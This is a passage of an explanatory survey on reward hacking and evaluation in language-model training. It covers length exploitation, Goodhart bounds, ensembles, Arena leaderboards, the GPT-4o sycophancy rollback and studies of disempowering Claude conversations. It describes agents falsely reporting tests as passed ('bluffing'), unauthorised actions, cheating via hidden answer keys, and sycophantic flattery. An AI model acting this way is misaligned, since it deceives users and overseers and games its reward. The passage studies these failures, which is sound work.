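The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because few WebGPT answers were of similar length before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15.1%. For Stack Exchange, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain by adding words.

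The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a rule that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length. Policies trained on this rule did about as well as those trained on learned preferences. The win rates come from simulated raters built on OpenAI models, which may favour longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The length-trained policy won 56% with an average of 118 tokens, so training on length must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policies did worse, falling to 51% on RLCD.

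The problem seems to come from the reward models. On WebGPT, the normal reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The normal reward model had apparently learned little besides length. They also tried stronger KL penalties, rescaled rewards, length penalties and discarding long outputs during training. Where training still worked, answers were usually shorter than with normal PPO but always longer than before training.

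The longer answers may still have been better, but a rise in reward and a win rate of nearly 60% are, even together, no evidence that a policy has learned anything subtle about what people prefer.

### A ceiling set by the data

Gao's curves show the effect of increasing optimisation, but they include no formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

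They imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer in the pool has probability p of being a usable reply to a particular prompt. The developer has M comparisons between answers and may move the policy at most K nats from the reference policy, which chooses without regard to reward. The gain Δ is the trained policy's average gold reward minus the reference policy's. Whatever training method the developer uses,

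Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from a general inequality that limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For normally distributed rewards and any positive number t, it gives

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the right-hand side, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence, which matches how gold reward initially rises with d in Gao's experiments.

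The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average 2pM are usable for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can do no better than to pick the best usable answer in the data. The highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and the extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an unknown answer.

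With p at 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly as data accumulate.

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain set by the data | KL divergence beyond which data are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.87σ | 4.1 nats |
| 300,000 | 3.58σ | 6.4 nats |
| 3,000,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats |

Raising M from 300,000 to 3 million multiplies the labelling cost by ten and lifts the ceiling by about 17%. With p at 0.1, the same increase would lift it by only about 10%. A developer can use the last column to judge how far to let the policy move. With 300,000 comparisons, going beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. If the policy may move only 4 nats, extra comparisons don't raise the ceiling.

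Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound, so within their model the bound can't be tightened by more than that factor. The model's questionable assumption is that rewards are independent, which means that learning one answer is bad because it invents a quotation teaches nothing about other answers with invented quotations. A real reward model is useful because it can generalise from one such answer to others. In the theory, only p represents generalisation, and nobody knows what its value would be for a real dataset.

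The experiment therefore matters more than the proof. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family provided the gold reward. The team trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, using prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward.

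When preference labels contained no noise, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With random errors in about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. But on the smallest proxy, log M did about as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2% without noise, and slightly better with it), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Because the fitted lines could take any height and slope, they test the shape of the bound but not its level.

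Each peak is a best case, because the researchers chose N using the gold reward itself. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they left human preferences for future work.

### When a KL limit fails to protect

In that model the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), because normally distributed rewards are very rarely extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy.

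Suppose a policy raises its average proxy reward by 10 without improving its answers. It mostly gives its usual answers but occasionally writes one that the reward model greatly overrates. If the error is 1,000 points, 1% of such answers is enough. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for two error distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the reward model overrates an answer from the reference policy by at least t points with probability 1/t², and in the light-tailed one that probability is e^(−t).

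| Size of error (t) | Share of answers needed | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the errors have heavy tails, the policy can reach the same reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by exploiting rarer and larger ones. With light tails, that reward always requires a divergence of about 10 nats, so a limit of 5 nats would rule it out.

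*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a penalty based on the χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. The χ² divergence uses squared probability ratios, so it gives much more weight than KL to large increases in the probability of rare answers. In the heavy-tailed example, it stays close to 100 in all three rows. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, the χ² penalty would also fail.

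Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. To find out whether this case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a language model, and mostly so on random tokens. A deliberate search for overrated strings found none that a model could usefully exploit. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

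Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falls in gold reward that experimenters have observed. But if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should not have fallen at all. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. The evidence on length supports them, since the proxy's error grows with length, which training increases. Their theorem on heavy tails also proves only that bad policies exist within the limit, not that training would find one. A reward with a fixed maximum would rule out the heavy-tailed failure.

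A model's accuracy can fall even when its KL divergence is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training as its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was below 0.01 throughout, though training logs often give KL per token, so this figure may not be comparable with the ones above. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

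### Ensembles, pessimism and early stopping

One defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Coste's team trained five models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score two answers as follows.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
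|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Odd answer | 3.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

One reward model overrates the odd answer so badly that this answer gets the highest average score, but it loses under the two cautious rules.

The team repeated Gao's experiment with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but plain averaging still overoptimised on noisy labels. Ensembles ended with about 75% more gold reward than the average single reward model, or 30% more when the labels were clean.

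With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles need more computing resources to train and run, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three separate models.

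The reversed labels in this test were random, so different reward models could make different mistakes. Raters' errors, however, are often systematic. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, all five reward models will learn the same preference, and disagreement between their scores will not reveal it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that several forms of reward hacking survived because every member of the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they did not eliminate the problem.

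Other methods apply the same caution, called pessimism, without an ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a second model learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, and the method lowers the answer's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while accuracy with this method kept improving. The gains elsewhere look modest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares a pessimistic method with ordinary best-of-8,192 on harder mathematics problems. The pessimistic method's largest advantage was 5 points, using the best setting of its main parameter, and each result had a margin of error of about 4 points.

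A reward model can also be trained to be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one, because the penalty also excluded good policies far from the reference. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) discouraged extreme scores by pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the resulting policy's answers were 40% shorter and its win rate was 7% higher. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so length is unlikely to explain the higher win rate.

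Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. If Gao's constants stayed the same in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward. With the constants used earlier for reinforcement learning, two rounds would double the peak gain, from 1.36 to about 2.72, and the peak would come at twice the distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it is probably far too optimistic because each round would start where the formula is least reliable.

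The simplest defence is to stop early. In the best-of-N example, any N between about 150 and 22,000 gives at least 96% of the greatest possible gain, so a rough estimate of the peak is enough, and choosing an N near the low end saves computation with little loss. Reinforcement learning and DPO need closer monitoring, because training continues past the peak unless someone checks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-N must eventually do harm, and presents HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how hard to optimise.

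But finding the peak requires some measure of true quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which builds on HedgeTune, notes that developers usually can't query the gold reward at will and have to rely on a small number of calibration samples. If a reward model labels those samples, the developer will stop where that model's score peaks, so people have to judge the answers if the goal is to stop where their approval peaks.

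## Public voting on anonymous models

Arena, a public website, collects millions of human judgements by letting anyone compare two language models for free. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. It is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. After the visitor votes for the better answer, the site reveals which models wrote them. Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* notes that visitors can also choose the models, but according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, only anonymous votes count towards the rankings. Visitors therefore can't influence the rankings by simply voting for a favourite developer's name.

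Arena (2026) claims more than 10 million monthly users, who have held over 700 million conversations and cast over 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so the scores reflect the visitors who choose to vote.

A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into scores by finding the set of scores that makes all the votes together most probable. It can compare two models even if they were never paired directly. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. The fit places A about 70 points above B and 141 above C, and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. This prediction assumes that one score per model is enough, which may not hold if C is good at the requests that A handles badly.

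Arena reports scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of a given size always implies the same win rate.

| Lead (points) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 42 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

A 42-point lead looks large on a leaderboard, yet voters would still choose the lower-ranked model in 44 of 100 comparisons.

### Near-ties at the top

In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 points from 54,137 votes and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1446 from 21,340 votes. Both ranked first, because the site reports a tie when two models' confidence intervals overlap.

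A rough calculation supports the tie. For a model with n votes against well-matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points. That gives standard errors of 1.5 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Claude, and a 95% margin of about 5.5 points on the difference between them. The measured difference of 5 points is within that margin.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough.

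This can happen whenever the top two models are almost level. Suppose A and B each have 5,000 votes against well-matched opponents, and A leads by 0.2 points. Deleting one vote in which A beat B lowers A's score by about 0.07 points and raises B's by the same amount. Deleting two such votes moves the gap by about 0.28 points and puts B ahead. Deleting B's loss to a weak model that it should have beaten 95% of the time raises B's score almost twice as much as deleting a loss to an equal.

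By the same calculation, reversing a 10-point lead would require removing about 72 carefully chosen votes, so the result of Huang and colleagues doesn't mean that the whole ranking is fragile. It also doesn't mean that losing two votes at random would usually change the leader, because they searched for the most damaging votes, and 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion possible pairs. A lead that two votes can reverse is far smaller than the margin of error, so the data didn't show whether the first-place model was better or worse than the second.

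The result matters for cheating, since adding a few votes can have the same effect as removing them. Someone who recognised a model by its writing style could decide a near-tie with little effort. It also matters for publicity, because a developer can announce that its model came first even when it is not measurably better than the next one.

### Style control

More votes would shrink the margin of error, but they would not show what voters were responding to. In August 2024 the group behind the site introduced style control, which adds differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry regression, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for language-model judges:

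P(A chosen) = logistic(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The θ terms are the models' strengths. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ measures how strongly one of these differences affects votes. The group divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 100 extra words count for more between answers of 100 and 200 words (100/300 = 0.33) than between answers of 1,000 and 1,100 (100/2,100 = 0.05). It then standardised the results to make the γ values comparable.

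Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 points from length. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Those changes show that presentation and votes are correlated, but the regression can't separate style that helps the reader from style that only pleases. Someone resetting a router may need numbered steps, while in a reply to someone whose dog has died, they may look thorough but be no use. If voters favour lists in both cases, the regression estimates one average effect and discounts both answers for it.

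The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the four listed features. A model can still gain votes through flattery, jokes or a confident tone. To find out whether a format helps readers, researchers would have to present the same content in two formats and test what readers understood or could do with it.

### Private testing and unequal data

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers tested many private variants and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

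Publishing only the best score from many variants of a model exaggerates how good the model is, even if the variants are equally good. If each variant receives 3,000 votes, its score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest of 27 such scores will be about 13 points too high on average, purely by chance.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variant that comes first in testing would then score about 24 points above the average, with 17 points due to better answers (as voters judge them) and 7 due to luck. New votes after release would gradually remove the 7 points but leave the 17. A rival that could test only one variant would miss those 17 points, although its methods might be just as good.

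Singh and colleagues also objected that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more prompts and votes to learn from. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they trained a model with different amounts of Arena data, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the gain among human voters could be smaller.

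Arena replied that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to run more tests does not make the process unfair to another. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, since a small laboratory may not have 27 variants to submit. Arena also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because the public can't use them, which is reasonable for a leaderboard that people use to choose a model. But readers need to know how many variants a developer tested to correct its best score for selection, and Arena could publish that number without naming the variants.

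Outsiders can check part of the process. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the company has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. Private testing has continued. Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with over 400 public models evaluated.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, changed its policy, and added the downloadable version to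 the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

Voters really did like the experimental version's answers, which tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. Style control lowered it only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explained little of its success.

The dispute was mainly about labelling, because a score for one model is little guide to the performance of another with the same name. The difference in rank between Meta's two versions also suggests how much tuning for conversation can change a model's rank, although the versions may have differed in other ways. Neither rank shows which version gave more accurate answers, because voters don't have to check facts. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that factors in factual accuracy as well as votes.

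### Who votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, so the results depend partly on who visits. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If 70% of voters are programmers, A wins 55.5% of the votes. If preferences stay the same but only 20% of voters are programmers, A wins 48% and falls behind B.

Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. The voters are contributors in Scale's own network, who use a chat application that sometimes shows them two answers to compare. Because Scale has information about these voters, it can rank models separately by voters' country, language, age, education and profession. In the example, it could report the 60% and the 45% separately.

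Voters can be unrepresentative even when we know who they are. People who do data-labelling work may judge answers differently from other people, and may have picked up habits from their work guidelines. They may also resemble the raters whose choices trained the models. Prolific's *Leaderboards* describes another approach. Prolific, which recruits research participants, selected more than 20,000 people to cover different demographic groups, had them judge 27 models, and compares results across 22 groups. This gives more control over the sample, but recruited participants may bring less of their own work to the models than Arena's visitors do.

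Commercial ties affect both Arena and SEAL Showdown. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and Arena's customers include AI laboratories.

### Votes cast by a reward model

A new model needs thousands of votes before its score settles. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, in which a reward model supplies the first votes. Arena trained the reward model on millions of visitors' choices, and it produces a ranking in under an hour.

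AutoEval takes real prompts from the site that another model has already answered and has the new model answer them too. The reward model scores both answers, and a predicted preference of 60% counts as 0.6 of a vote for one answer and 0.4 for the other. The usual ranking method then combines these fractional votes with human votes on other models. Arena labels the result an AutoEval score and updates it when enough people have voted.

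To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In pairwise comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Neither AutoEval nor human votes can reliably separate models within 5 points of each other. Arena also reports that its reward model for text predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges.

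These are all Arena's own figures. The test is good in that the models were newer than the training data, so the reward model could not have learned their scores. As with judges, a high rank correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely. The head-to-head results are more informative, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes.

AutoEval's success on past models doesn't guarantee that it will work on models trained against a similar signal. The risk is the same as when a judge shares a bias with the reward model used in training. Suppose AutoEval's reward model overrates a reassuring tone, and one developer's new model has learned to use that tone more than other models do. If the reward model scored the new model's answers 0.2 too high, its AutoEval result would rise by about 35 points, even though people liked its answers no better than before.

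Developers have the data and the incentive to train this way. They can use the votes Arena releases as well as those on their own models, and LMArena has quoted one of its investors calling this signal indispensable to how leading laboratories improve their products. He had an interest in saying so, but the training can clearly work. In October 2026 Arena described using 5 million votes on images, together with written criteria, to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard. For language models, *Arena Learning* (2024) had already replaced the voters with a judge model that decided simulated contests, and trained on the results.

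Later human votes are a check on AutoEval. If one developer's models regularly lose points when people start voting, the reward model has probably been overrating them. But if people share the reward model's bias toward a reassuring tone, their votes will confirm the inflated score.

### An index of what agents do

Votes are even less informative when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program and run the tests. The agent makes a change, skips the tests and reports that they all passed. The user has no reason to doubt this and approves the work. An agent that reported it could not run the tests might get a worse rating.

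In its Agent Mode, where people give models whole jobs to do, Arena had seen agents present incomplete work as complete when they could have said what was missing, which Arena (2026) calls "bluffing". For the main Agent Arena leaderboard, Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares the outcomes instead of using side-by-side votes. The outcomes include whether users approve the result, whether they praise or complain, and how quickly the agent recovers from errors in its commands. Random assignment keeps a model from looking better just because it got easier jobs, but a successful bluff can still earn approval and praise.

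On 8 October 2026 Arena launched a separate Alignment Index. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the three kinds of failure it measures: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. An agent takes an unauthorised action when, for example, it deletes files without permission. False attribution means crediting facts or statements to the wrong source, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. Deceptive completion is a false claim to have finished a task, such as saying that tests were run when they weren't.

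Arena describes the index as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. The signals concern what the agent did and whether it described its work truthfully, while a vote records whether someone liked the result. For example, a record of the agent's commands can show that no test ran, even if the user never found out.

The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.3 percentage points, so the index could easily distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate, but not from a 1.2% rate.

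A good result on these three signals doesn't mean that a model behaves well in other respects. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, and they certainly used different tasks. Still, a developer could advertise a model as well-aligned by citing whichever test gave it the better result.

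## Ratings and outcomes in deployed chatbots

A company that runs its own chatbot can also learn from how people use it. Unlike hired raters, these users ask their own questions and are affected by the answers, but the company sees only what happens inside the product.

### What a product can record

Chatbots usually let people rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, or ask for a new one. The company can also log how long conversations last and how soon people come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that developers want to train on such feedback because it is free and keeps arriving, and because people use a model more when it satisfies them.

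Most of these signals are ambiguous. Someone who asks for a new answer may have spotted a mistake, or may want a second version to choose from. Someone who returns every day may find the chatbot useful, or may no longer feel able to decide things without it. A thumbs up is easier to interpret, but it applies to a single answer, so it doesn't supply the preference pairs that reward models usually learn from.

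Users also decide whether to leave a rating. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Thumbs up then make up 64% of the ratings. If a new version has a warmer tone that prompts 2% of satisfied users to leave a rating, the figure rises to 78%, although the share of users who are satisfied hasn't changed.

Companies compare two versions with A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to the new version and others to the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures used in the company's tests as thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so any difference in return visits beyond chance must come from the version. Random assignment doesn't fix the problem with ratings, because the new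 version can change which users leave them.

Later benefits to the user are much harder to observe. Someone who asks whether to resign can rate the answer within seconds, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. By then they have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Users may also give a thumbs up for a task that the chatbot only claims to have done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

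In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, and began withdrawing it four days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

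OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how adding a signal can change which answer scores higher. A user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while an enthusiastic answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the enthusiastic answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, although the main reward scores are the same.

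| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

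OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test may well have accurately measured whether people liked the model, but it did not measure whether the model was right to agree with them.

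OpenAI monitored the new version for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had monitored user feedback among other signals, so feedback from a full release may reveal problems that a small test misses. OpenAI did not specify whether thumbs ratings or written complaints had alerted it to the problem.

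OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and when it acted, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could measure how much the thumbs signal contributed by training the same update with and without it and comparing the two models on a sycophancy test, but it reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. The episode is therefore good evidence that an A/B test can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs ratings causes it.

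OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to try new models on volunteers first. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But a person can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that never contradicts them, so measuring long-term satisfaction doesn't replace checking the answers.

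### Thumbs ratings of conversations that may mislead

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude give a broader view of what users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Claude conversations for ones that might leave people worse off and examined how users rated them. Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

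| Potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life |

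A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. This standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all except those that people rated severe.

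The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each exceeded one in 10,000. Because these rates are so low, even small classification errors could distort them. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, they would produce 750 false alarms. The analysis may also have missed cases, since the filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations in a test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

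The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even with a good deal of error. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an average over the whole product would hide much of the problem.

The team classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential drew a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't merely because programmers complain more than people seeking advice.

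Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs up was again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the team often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because users who have come to believe an error have no reason to rate the response poorly.

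Sharma's team points out that a rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked forty replies and disliked the one that led the classifier to flag the conversation. No one knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Length may also affect ratings, because many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a conversation tend to leave before then. Comparing conversations of similar length would help rule this out.

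Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated data during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but the team could not identify the cause. A change in what people rate could produce such a rise without any change in Claude's behaviour. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are flagged and another 40 are complaints about plain errors, halving those complaints leaves 5 flagged conversations out of 80, which raises their share from 5% to 6.25%.

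The team also tested whether a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model trained on preferences) would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of N answers to each prompt. Increasing N barely changed the share of disempowering answers.

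Suppose 40% of the answers are disempowering and a selector picks one answer from each set of four. A selector that avoided disempowering answers whenever possible would reduce their share to 3%, and one that picked them whenever possible would raise it to 87%. The standard preference model would leave it near 40%. It apparently lacked the preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did little to filter them out either. The model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

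### What approval does to people's judgement

Ratings of past conversations can't show whether a sycophantic answer changes what someone thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning people to approving or disapproving answers. They first confirmed that ordinary chatbots approve too readily, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven language models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

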